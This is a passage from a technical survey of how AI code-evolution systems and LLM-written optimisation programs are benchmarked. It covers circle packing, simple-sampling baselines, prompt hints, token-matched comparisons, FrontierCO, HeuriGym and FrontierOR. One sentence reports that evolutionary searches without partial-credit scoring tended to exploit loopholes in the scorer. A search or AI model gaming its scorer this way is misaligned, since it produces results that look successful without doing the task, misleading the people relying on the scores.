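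The loop improves a program, and the program searches for a packing. An example program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries five starting layouts, moves the centres by simulated annealing, refines them with many small adjustments and then sets the radii. The hard part is choosing the 52 coordinates of the centres. Setting the radii is easy because, once the centres are fixed, every constraint is linear in the radii (for instance, $r_i + r_j$ can't exceed the distance between the two centres), and a standard solver finds the best radii exactly.

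A packing worked out by hand comes fairly close to the record. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 fit in a unit square as a five-by-five grid, and their radii sum to 2.5. One more circle, of radius $0.1(\sqrt{2} - 1)$, or about 0.0414, fits in the gap between any four of them and brings the total to 2.5414. The best known packing before AlphaEvolve reached 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* puts the record as of November 2026 at 2.635983. The improvement since AlphaEvolve is therefore less than 0.005% of the total.

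The score on this problem barely distinguishes the leading systems from one another, but the same systems can score much lower in less favourable set-ups. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve three times with each of two models, for 100 rounds each time. Its best result was 2.5414, exactly the value of the grid with one small circle added. ShinkaEvolve reached only about 2.52 with GPT-5 but 2.6358 with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and its makers had earlier reported 2.63598 with a mixture of other models. Depending on the model and the number of rounds, ShinkaEvolve therefore either fell below the grid value, which can be worked out by hand, or matched the record to five decimal places.

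### Simple sampling against ShinkaEvolve

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether the loop improves results enough to justify its complexity by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling has the model write a program from scratch many times and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling generates ten batches of 20 programs, then starts afresh. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without crashing, along with their scores. But neither method uses scores to select programs until it picks the best one at the end.

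Every method had a budget of $20 per problem, used Gemini 2.5 models and received the same prompt, which contained very little mathematical advice. ShinkaEvolve's own published run on the circles had cost about $12, so $20 was not unusually low. The researchers also had no obvious motive to make ShinkaEvolve look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs. They tested the methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work, and the table gives the best value each method found.

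| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
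| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| 26 circles | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five. Because of the expense, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and a second run could have changed several results, so the table doesn't show that simple sampling is better. But any advantage ShinkaEvolve had was too small or too irregular to appear in nine problems, although it took about ten hours on each and the simple methods took between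 one and three.

The result on ten problems from ALE-Bench was more one-sided. Each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues offer two possible reasons. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits parts of a file, whereas the simple methods rewrite the whole program, and its strictly step-by-step search can settle early on a poor approach. However, 50 programs is a short run for a method that has to find good programs before it can build on them.

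The skill view relies on contest problems like these, so the result bears on it directly. Extra attempts raise scores on these problems. But if random restarts do as well as selection and recombination, a high score from an evolutionary system is poor evidence that those steps helped.

### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle-packing problem includes several hints: the best arrangement probably mixes circle sizes, larger circles should go near the middle, hybrid layouts tend to score best, and a solver can set the radii once the centres are known. It also includes the score to beat. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published value in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with the minimal prompt and everything else unchanged.

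With only six runs, the four successes would be split between the prompts this way one time in five even if the prompt made no difference. Still, the minimal prompt's low success rate suggests that ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing win in the table was partly due to luck.

The same hints made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes they saw their own system make, and that other methods make those mistakes less often. In an earlier version of the study, independent sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's value with 1,000 attempts, once the prompt included a function that computes the best radii exactly. Giving every method the same hints can therefore still make a comparison unfair if the hints suit one method better than the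 others.

How much hints matter also varies by problem. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, removed the advice and the starting program from the circle task and got the same best score. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which asks how little a function must overlap with shifted copies of its complement, removing the starting program made the results clearly worse. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, their method had stalled at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. It reached 99% after they switched to a different model, dropped the starting code and told the model that the known solution has tens of thousands of widely spaced elements. Because they made these changes together, the improvement cannot be attributed to the hint alone.

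### A better formulation

People also decide what the programs may search over, and the uncertainty inequality shows how much this choice can matter. The inequality concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat{f}$, which expresses $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For symmetric functions with $f(0)$ and $\hat{f}(0)$ no greater than zero, the product $A(f)A(\hat{f})$ is always at least some constant $C$, whose exact value is unknown. Any such function gives an upper bound on $C$, and a lower product gives a better bound.

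Mathematicians had earlier built a good example from a family of special polynomials,

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2},$$

and found a ceiling of 0.3523 by tuning the four weights $\alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_3$. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods tuned the same four weights and all arrived at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and let the sum run to $n = 7$, which gives eight weights. For the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all found 0.3482. On these rounded figures, the search had lowered the ceiling by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

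This is the best single piece of evidence for the view. The choice of search method made no visible difference before or after the change, and the larger gain came from a decision by the researchers. Such a decision can also make results worse. When they allowed only step functions with ten steps on Erdős's problem, where lower is better, all three methods got stuck at 0.3824, well above the usual 0.3809.

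Accounts differ on how much set-up AlphaEvolve needs. Google DeepMind reports that it could set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with the system, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the search should reward. Both can be true, because new research questions lack the obvious scorer that a standard packing problem has. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes one such research question, where full solutions were so rare that the scorer had to give partial credit. Without it, the search tended to stall or exploit loopholes in the scorer.

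These comparisons did not test whether a language model could have proposed the eight-weight version, because the systems' designers had fixed the formulation beforehand.

### 593 spheres and larger budgets

Defenders of code evolution can point to the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, for example, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Both simple methods stopped at 438, about a quarter below the earlier record. In the table, this is a win for simple sampling because ShinkaEvolve reached only 402, but all three methods fell well short of the earlier record.

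The gap between 438 and 593 shows that some set-up does far better than $20 of sampling, but not which part of it is responsible. Nobody outside Google knows how much the AlphaEvolve run cost, and Gideoni and colleagues think it probably had a much higher budget and more expert knowledge. They also observe that models tend to write out the vectors for this problem directly and, at least at first, do not extend known constructions. The only evolving system in the comparison came last under equal conditions, so the 593 result isn't enough to show that the evolutionary loop helps.

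A related reply is that evolution helps only in longer runs. Gideoni and colleagues answer with a later study of formal mathematical proofs, in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But proof search is a different task, and even a "very simple" loop may do something that independent sampling doesn't.

Beck and colleagues' method, Hill Sampling, always asks the model to edit the best program so far. It keeps no archive, makes no effort to preserve variety and never combines programs. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, it reached 2.635983 on the circle-packing problem in under five hours, after 14 rounds of 512 attempts. In their main comparison, always editing the original program did clearly worse on that problem, so some memory of past success was useful. On Erdős's problem, they also tried adding most of the usual search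 features, such as separate populations and prompts with several earlier programs, but none gave a significant improvement.

The largest study also supports this view. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took apart two well-known systems and tested 30 search strategies on 12 pairings of a model with a problem, using more than 3.1 million model responses. The baseline was again to keep editing the best program. The most successful alternative did this 80% of the time and otherwise went back to a random earlier program. It beat the baseline on a majority of the pairings in 91% of resampled comparisons. However, with 30 strategies tested, one was likely to look good by chance, and the advantage was no longer significant after correcting for this. The full OpenEvolve recipe ranked last, at 3% on the same measure.

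Gupta and colleagues found a modest gain from managing the budget during a run. They started 12 runs with different strategies and dropped the weakest at intervals, which raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75% on the same total budget as five full baseline runs.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Most of these studies measure search effort by the number of programs generated, but some programs take more computing to generate than others. A prompt for code evolution includes the parent program and often several others, so it gets longer as the programs do. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) instead counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, an evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and an independently sampled one took between 4,000 and 6,000. Comparing the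 two methods at equal numbers of programs therefore lets evolution use about six times as many tokens.

They then gave both sides the same number of tokens on five tasks, with three evolving systems on each. Evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23% to 28%. That problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Repeating the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar split.

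A lead of "5% or less" can be misleading. In circle packing, two of the three systems beat independent sampling by 4%. If evolution scored near the record, independent sampling scored about 2.53, roughly the level of the pencil-and-paper grid. A 4% lead would be trivial on some tasks, but here it covers nearly all the distance from that grid to the record. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gideoni and colleagues had got 2.632 from independent sampling, so the value of evolution seems to depend on how good the model's first attempts are.

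Two further findings favour evolution. Independent sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks by the end of the comparison, while the evolving systems were still gaining, so a larger budget would probably have widened their lead. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three tasks from computer systems, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 30% on average and by more than 50% on Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions. The reply about longer runs therefore holds at equal cost only for some problems and models.

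The number of separate runs can also decide which system looks best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran each system 40 times and compared a typical single run with the best of the 40. On the circles, EvoX averaged 2.6141 in a single run, which is below the old human record, but its best-of-40 score was 2.6360, which is above it. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last of three systems with one run and first with 40. Many papers in the field report one to three runs.

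### EvoX and Frontier-CS

EvoX is the strongest reply from the newer systems. Earlier loops keep the same rules throughout for choosing parents and requesting changes. EvoX begins with random choices and has a language model rewrite those rules whenever progress stalls. If the best score rises from $s_0$ to $s_1$ over a window of $W$ attempts, the rules in force earn

$$J = \frac{(s_1 - s_0)\log(1 + s_0)}{\sqrt{W}},$$

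which gives extra weight to gains from an already high score. The model sees these figures when it writes the next set of rules.

On the ten ALE-Bench problems, Liu and colleagues report average scores of 1,958.2 for EvoX, 1,914.6 for ShinkaEvolve and 1,902.9 for OpenEvolve. All three started from ALE-Agent's programs, which already averaged 1,874.8, so most of each final score came from those programs. With only ten problems, EvoX's 44-point lead over ShinkaEvolve could be noise.

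Frontier-CS offers better evidence because it is much larger. Liu and colleagues used 172 of its tasks. In 38, the goal is to find the best value of some quantity; in 62, to construct an object that meets certain rules; and in 72, to write a program that identifies a hidden instance by making queries. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 matches the best known human or optimal solution. EvoX had a mean score of 62.6 and a median of 75.5, about a third higher than OpenEvolve's median of 56.2. A gap that large over so many tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

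Each system had 100 attempts, but their budgets were not equal. Oved and colleagues' figures suggest that the difference is small, since EvoX used about 17% more tokens per program than OpenEvolve on their tasks. The choice of systems for comparison is a greater weakness. Liu and colleagues compared EvoX on Frontier-CS with other elaborate systems, although Gupta and colleagues had found that OpenEvolve's full method did worse than simply editing the best program. The same limitation applies to *CodeEvolve* (2025), which reports beating OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets.

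For the mathematical and systems tasks, Liu and colleagues do report results for a plain version that picks its parents at random. With GPT-5, EvoX did far better than this version on circle packing, averaging 2.632 against 2.491, but the random version was slightly cheaper on Cloudcast, averaging 659 against 662. EvoX's most striking systems result was a score of 30.52 for placing models on graphics processors, where its rivals reached about 26.3. Only one of its three runs scored that high, and the overall average of 27.67 implies that the other two averaged about 26.2, close to the rivals' scores.

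EvoX's gains therefore hold against other code evolution systems at equal numbers of attempts. Oved and colleagues compared it with independent sampling at equal token cost and found that its lead was 28% on the Heilbronn problem and between 0% and 5% on the other four tasks. Nobody has yet published that comparison for Frontier-CS.

### How much the model matters

There is a strong case against crediting scores to the search method, but a much weaker one against crediting them to the model, and some of the best evidence for the model's role comes from the same studies. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on the Heilbronn problem, switching models changed the score far more than improving the search did. With their simple baseline, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 24.5%, Qwen3-4B 56.1% and gpt-oss-20b 91.3%, although gpt-oss-20b had only a fifth as many attempts as the other two. The larger gpt-oss-120b averaged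 89.8% with half as many attempts as gpt-oss-20b. The best of their budget-management schemes raised gpt-oss-20b's score only from 91.3% to 95.1%.

Baek compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol using one plain prompt and no evolution, and found a similarly large difference. A score can support a claim about a model when the prompt, budget, starting program and scorer all stay the same, as they did in that comparison. Rankings that combine results from each developer's best set-up don't meet that condition.

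Most of the comparisons between search methods also used small or older models, from Gemini 2.5 to GPT-5 mini. Liu and colleagues noticed that on some tasks a strong model writes such good programs that even choosing parent programs at random leads to progress. If that holds more widely, the choice of search method will matter less as models improve, and the formulation and scorer will matter relatively more.

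## The view that tests leave out the hard part of real problems

In most of the tests described so far, people had settled the formulation and the scorer before the AI system began. Some researchers think this removes the hardest part of the job. A firm usually starts from a description in ordinary language, which may accidentally leave out constraints. Its instances may have tens of thousands of variables. If it already owns a good solver, a new program is worth having only if it beats that solver.

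### Larger and less regular instances

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests realistic instances of eight well-known problems, including the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing and facility location. The instances come from competitions, public libraries and research papers instead of being generated at random. Each problem has an easy set, which the best conventional solvers can now usually solve to within 1% in an hour, and a hard set of instances that are still open or need very heavy computation. The largest instance is a travelling salesman problem with 10 million cities, whereas early studies of neural networks on that problem commonly used 100 or fewer.

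Most of the 16 methods tested were learned solvers, which are neural networks trained on many example instances to produce or guide solutions to new ones. In the others, a language model wrote and revised programs. Each method had one hour per instance and one processor core, plus a graphics processor for the neural networks. The gap in this study runs from 0 to 100%, and a method that returns no feasible answer gets 100%.

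LEHD, a learned routing solver, had a published gap of 0.72% on a standard travelling salesman test. On the new instances, its average gap was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set. The 10% is the fairer comparison, because the 77% partly reflects LEHD's failure to return an answer for the largest map within the hour. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the decline to training. Earlier studies trained and tested networks on random maps of one fixed size, while these instances vary in size and structure.

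Their results also show how a weak reference can mislead. On the easy travelling salesman instances, DIFUSCO, another learned solver, had a gap of 4.19%, while LKH-3, the leading conventional program for the problem, had a gap of 0.03%. A paper that compared DIFUSCO only with the simple heuristic it builds on, which had a gap of 20.09%, would report a great success.

The programs that language models wrote did better than this pattern suggests, though unevenly. ReEvo, the best of the three systems, averaged 7.25% across the easy sets and 19.25% across the hard ones. But FunSearch produced a program that beat HGS, a leading vehicle-routing solver, on the hard routing instances. The same kind of system fell far behind on the travelling salesman problem, which is also about routing. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models can combine known heuristics but cannot tell in advance which combination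 will work.

### Expert programs as the standard

*HeuriGym* avoids a weak reference by comparing each program with the best published expert one. It also excludes any problem whose most-cited paper had 1,000 citations or more, so that models would be less likely to recall a standard method. The nine remaining problems have 218 instances in total. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.62 on the quality-yield index, where 1 means matching the expert throughout.

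Much of the shortfall came from programs that gave no valid answer. Gemini's first programs produced feasible answers for only 20.2% of instances. After ten rounds of feedback, it had found a feasible answer at least once for 65.1%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 53.2% and 74.8%. The failed programs called nonexistent library functions, misread constraints, contained faulty logic or ran out of time.

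Feedback mattered a great deal on the hardest problems. On a delivery problem with time windows, Gemini scored 0.42 with five example instances and ten rounds of feedback. It scored about 0.235 with only one round, and about the same with ten rounds but no examples. Three code evolution systems built on Gemini did worse than Gemini alone, at about 0.45. According to the benchmark's paper, this was because the systems did not pass error messages back to the model. They had also been designed for programs of under 20 lines, and these problems typically need more than 300.

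The models in the study date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so 0.62 is a poor guide to what current models can do. The researchers also point out that even their expert standard is a proxy for practical success, because a protein design still has to work in a laboratory and engineers have to confirm a chip design with slow specialist tools.

### What a model receives in FrontierOR

*FrontierOR* combines all three demands of practical problems: prose, size and strong competition. It has 180 tasks, each based on a paper published between 1992 and 2025, mostly in leading operations research journals. The large instances of a typical task have about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints, and the largest in the benchmark have up to about 100 million variables.

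Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026), in *The FrontierOR Challenge*, print one of the tasks in full. A telecommunications operator has a network of links with limited capacity and a list of call groups. Each group has an origin, a destination, a bandwidth requirement and a revenue. The operator must send each group along a single path or reject it, and wants to lose as little revenue as possible. The description runs to several paragraphs without a formula. From it, the model has to work out rules such as

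$$\sum_k d_k\,x_{ka} \le u_a \quad \text{for every link } a,$$

where $d_k$ is the bandwidth that group $k$ needs, $u_a$ is the capacity of the link, and $x_{ka}$ is 1 if the group's path uses the link and 0 if not. It also needs rules that keep each path connected from origin to destination.

*FrontierOR* used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft the tasks from the papers. Fifteen operations researchers then spent three weeks comparing the drafts with the papers, about 12 tasks each, and most tasks went through two or three rounds of repair. Since a Claude model wrote the descriptions, they might suit Claude models best. To check this, *FrontierOR* had OpenAI's Codex rewrite 20 of them, and Opus 4.6's main score fell by five percentage points while its other scores rose slightly. This is a weak check because the 20 tasks were chosen from those on which Opus had done well, so some decline on a second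 attempt would be normal.

The model receives the description and the file formats, but not the formulation, the test instances or the program that checks its answers. It writes a complete Python program, which may call Gurobi. The program first runs on a tiny instance. If it crashes, the model receives the error and can try to repair the program up to five times. A program is not tested further if its answer is infeasible or more than 10% worse than the reference. The others run on five large instances, with one processor core, one hour per instance and no internet access.

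### Scoring one bin-packing instance

The main measure is quality-time efficiency, or QTE. A program passes on an instance if its answer is feasible, is within 1% of Gurobi's answer or better, and took no longer than Gurobi did. For $M$ instances,

$$\text{QTE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[g_i \le 0.01] \cdot \mathbb{1}[t_i \le t_i^{G}].$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 for a feasible answer and 0 otherwise, $t_i$ and $t_i^G$ are the running times of the program and of Gurobi, and each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a minimisation problem, $g_i = (f_i - f_i^G)/|f_i^G|$, where $f_i$ and $f_i^G$ are the costs of the program's answer and of Gurobi's. For a maximisation problem, the sign is reversed. An answer better than Gurobi's has a negative $g_i$ and passes the quality condition.

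One task is to pack items into as few identical bins as possible. On one of its large instances, Gurobi used 53 bins and took 161.55 seconds. Two models wrote programs that also reached 53:

| Program | Bins | Gap | Seconds | Within 1%? | Passes QTE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 0% | 6.58 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53 | 0% | 306.08 | yes | no |

Both programs had started from packings with 54 bins. If either had stopped there, its gap would have been 1/53, or 1.9%, and it would have failed no matter how fast it was.

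The difference in speed comes from the formulation. The slower program has a variable for each type of item in each bin. Swapping the contents of two bins gives the same packing but different values of the variables, so the solver can waste time on huge numbers of duplicates. GPT-5.6 Sol's program instead chooses among patterns, where a pattern is one way of filling a bin. It starts with a few patterns and solves a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of a bin. The solution puts a price $\pi_j$ on each type of item. The program then looks for a new pattern, with $a_j$ items of type $j$, for which

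$$\sum_j \pi_j a_j > 1.$$

Such a pattern packs items worth more than the one bin it uses, so it may improve the solution. Finding one is a knapsack problem. The program adds the pattern and searches again until no such pattern is left, then chooses a whole number of times to use each pattern it has collected. Operations researchers call this method column generation, and nothing in the task description suggests it.

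### Where the programs fail

Claude Fable 5 has the highest QTE on the full set, 0.39. The published rates also break down the results on the other instances.

| Model | No feasible answer | Feasible, but more than 1% worse | Good, but slower than Gurobi | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% | 9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 9% | 13% | 25% |
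| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 5% | 7% | 22% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 91% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

All of these models except Claude Fable 5 left more than 40% of instances without a feasible answer. Crashes were rarely the cause, since at least 93% of the programs ran, apart from LLaMA's. The most common errors were wrong constraints and answers in the wrong format. In a task about power stations, Qwen3.8-Max's program limited how fast a generator could increase its output from one period to the next but did not apply this limit to the first period. The generator started at 166.88 units, above its limit of 140. In the telecommunications task, DeepSeek-R1 gave rejected call groups a path along links that did not exist. Ordinary programming mistakes were the largest category of Claude Fable 5's errors, at 32%.

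The strict 1% rule explains little of this. With a tolerance of 10%, the highest QTE would still be only 0.43. A check for whether models remembered the source papers also left the leading models unchanged.

The benchmark's makers gave five strong models the mathematical formulation of 50 tasks, and the average QTE went from 0.29 to 0.28. Claude Fable 5 improved from 0.34 to 0.44, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.28 to 0.20. For most of these models, writing a correct and fast program seems to be harder than understanding the description. This only partly weakens the argument that understanding the problem is the hard part in practice, because reviewers had checked that every description was complete and had only one reasonable reading, and a firm's own account of its problem is unlikely to be that clear.

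### Specialised algorithms as the reference

Gurobi is a strong general-purpose solver, but many of the source papers present an algorithm that works better for one particular problem. *FrontierOR* therefore also uses its own implementations of those algorithms as the reference. Claude Fable 5 fell from 0.39 to 0.22 under this standard, almost entirely because the specialised algorithms reached answers of similar quality sooner than Gurobi did. The model's share of good answers hardly changed, going from 0.60 to 0.58.

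The original 0.39 looks better in light of the same experiment, where the specialised algorithms had a QTE of only 0.63 when measured against Gurobi. An expert would therefore score below 1, and Claude Fable 5's score is about three-fifths that of the published methods. The experiment used new Python versions of these algorithms, some of which originally relied on other languages or special solver features, so the originals might do better.

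Gurobi's answers are also not always a demanding standard. When it ran out of time before proving its answer optimal, the median gap between the answer and the bound was 24.3%. Some of those answers may be nearly optimal, but others may be poor, and a program could pass by matching a poor one.

### Higher scores on harder problems

The benchmark has a hard subset of 50 tasks, chosen because they are very large or belong to families known to be difficult, and because they were hard for Gurobi to solve. All twelve models found feasible answers and good answers less often on this subset than on the full set. Yet four of them had a higher QTE on the subset, including Claude Fable 5 (0.51, compared with 0.39 on the full set) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.36, compared with 0.30).

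The time condition explains the higher scores on the hard subset. Gurobi uses most or all of its hour on nearly all the hard instances, so a program that finds a good answer within the limit almost always finishes no later than Gurobi. On the full set, Claude Fable 5 had good answers for 60% of instances but passed only 39%, because Gurobi was often faster. On the hard subset, it had good answers for 53% and passed 51%. When the specialised algorithms are the reference, its QTE on the hard subset drops to 0.20. These tasks are hard for Gurobi in particular, and the higher scores show where a general solver leaves room for improvement.

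### Twenty revisions with feedback

The scores so far are one-shot: the model writes its program without seeing how good the program's answers are. The benchmark's makers also tested three systems that revise a program using feedback. For each hard task, all three started from the program written by the best one-shot model and used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve it. They could evaluate 20 candidates per task on one large instance. The other four large instances were held out for the final score.

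| System | QTE on development instances | QTE on held-out instances |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| EoH | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| CORAL | 0.98 | 0.78 |

CORAL has several AI agents that choose their own next steps and share what they learn. Some of the benchmark's makers also helped develop CORAL, but its lead over the other two is too small to matter. The improvement over the starting program is much larger, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 39.5 percentage points for CORAL.

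Twenty revisions take little time compared with the weeks an expert might spend on such a problem. They also raised the held-out score above 0.67, the specialised algorithms' score on the hard subset by the same measure. This result counts against treating 0.39 as the limit of what AI can do on industrial problems.

However, the drop from 0.98 to 0.78 should concern users. Each task had only one development instance, and a program can pass on that instance and fail on others. One evolved program for cutting material from stock passed on its development instance but exceeded the one-hour limit on all four held-out ones. CORAL improved the held-out score on 22 tasks and lowered it on 7. A firm that tested a new program on only one week's data would similarly risk having it fail in other weeks.

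### GPT-5.6 Sol in two studies

GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best published method on almost every instance in Baek's study, but it scored 0.22 in *FrontierOR*. Both results can be right because the two tests differ in at least four ways.

| | Baek | FrontierOR |
|---|---|---|
| Description | full mathematical specification | prose |
| Typical size | up to 21 queues, or 200 products in two of three assortment types | about 40,000 variables |
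| Tools while designing | up to 50 runs of Python, one hour in total | none |
| Feedback | whatever the model chooses to test | error messages from crashes |

The difference in description may matter less than it seems, since supplying the formulation did not help most of the five models tested, although GPT-5.6 Sol was not among them. Instance size matters more directly. Some of Baek's instances were small enough for exact methods, and the model identified these and used exact methods on them. Exact methods are not an option for most of the large instances in *FrontierOR*.

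Feasibility is probably the largest factor. In Baek's inventory problems, any whole number between zero and the maximum order is a valid decision, so a program can hardly violate a constraint. Many assortment problems only limit how many products a shop may offer. But a power-station schedule has to satisfy dozens of interlocking requirements, and violating one invalidates the whole answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave no feasible answer on 66% of the large instances. When it did give one, it passed about 65% of the time, compared with about 57% for Claude Fable 5. Its feasible answers may have come from easier tasks, so the comparison does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol designs better algorithms. It does suggest that the model's score of 0.22 mostly reflects broken constraints and formats, and much less the quality of its algorithms.

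A model that could run its code would catch many such mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.09 on the hard subset when it had to write programs without running them. As the model inside CORAL, with a better starting program and feedback from a checker, it helped produce programs that scored 0.78. The starting program accounts for 0.51 of that, but most of the rest came from the model's revisions.

### More cores, more time and better tools

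Defenders of AI systems can object that nobody would use an AI programmer this way. A firm would let it test its code, run the result on a modern machine and wait overnight if necessary.

The limits on hardware and time are the weaker part of this objection, since Gurobi was limited to one core and the same hour. Firms normally run it on several cores, and a longer run would improve its answers on many instances, which would raise the standard. It is unclear which side would gain more from looser limits. The complaint about one-shot writing is much stronger, and the results with feedback largely support it.

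Even so, better conditions do not remove every shortfall. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* reports on four coding agents, which are AI systems that can read, edit and run code on their own. The agents received feedback on complete test runs. On three industrial problems, they could receive it up to 50 times per task, and the finished programs could use several cores. When the agents started from an existing solver, they often improved it. One task was flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same machines in the same order and the program chooses the sequence of jobs. On 180 unseen instances, the agents cut the original program's gap from 2.05% to between 0.45% and 1.08%.

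In the same study, the size of the agents' improvement on the travelling salesman problem depends heavily on which version of the solver is used as the reference. The agents started from a leading solver with a gap of 2.24% on unseen maps of 21,000 to 48,000 cities, and reduced the gap to between 0.014% and 0.073%. Changing one setting of the original solver, its population size, from 300 to 100 also reduced the gap to 0.014%, and none of the agents beat that adjusted version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the four agents on the development maps but the worst on the unseen ones, mostly because of the two largest maps.

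When the agents had to write solvers from scratch, they beat the human-designed programs on flow-shop scheduling. They remained far behind expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem and on two of the industrial problems, cutting glass and loading trucks. The from-scratch tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, so these results may understate what the best current systems can do.

Recent evidence also shows AI systems beating strong commercial solvers on large problems. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), coding agents using only open-source tools and their own code found schedules better than the best published ones in all three families of scheduling problems they worked on. Their programs could match or beat the commercial solvers CP Optimizer and Hexaly on the same budget. One program, without any changes, improved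 the best known schedules for all ten instances in its family and fully solved two of them. The agents did best on instances with structure that general-purpose solvers do not exploit, which fits the results on the hard subset of *FrontierOR*. But the study covers a single model, and its instances were fully specified, so it addresses the doubts about size and strong competitors better than the doubt about problems described in prose.

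A competition in early 2027 will combine problems described in prose, unseen instances and repeated feedback. In January, Wang and colleagues will release 60 of the *FrontierOR* problems, in weekly rounds of 15, to teams that build AI systems for designing algorithms. On the main track, the organisers will run each program on hidden instances with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a time limit of ten seconds to five minutes. Programs on this track may use only open-source software, so they cannot use Gurobi. The final, from 8 to 14 February, will use new problems from outside the published benchmark.

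## The view that new algorithms and proofs are the better measure

Every benchmark described so far relies on people to choose the instances and supply the reference answers. Some researchers would rather judge AI by whether it solves open problems. An open problem has no known solution for a model to memorise, and no expert's score to cap the measurement. People can check a proof line by line, or write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Until 2026 this view rested on a handful of examples, mostly small records of the kind that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve set, but there is now far more evidence for it.

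### From 49 multiplications to 48

The best-known early example is in multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that programs multiply constantly in graphics, simulation and AI. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its code evolution system, had found a method that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

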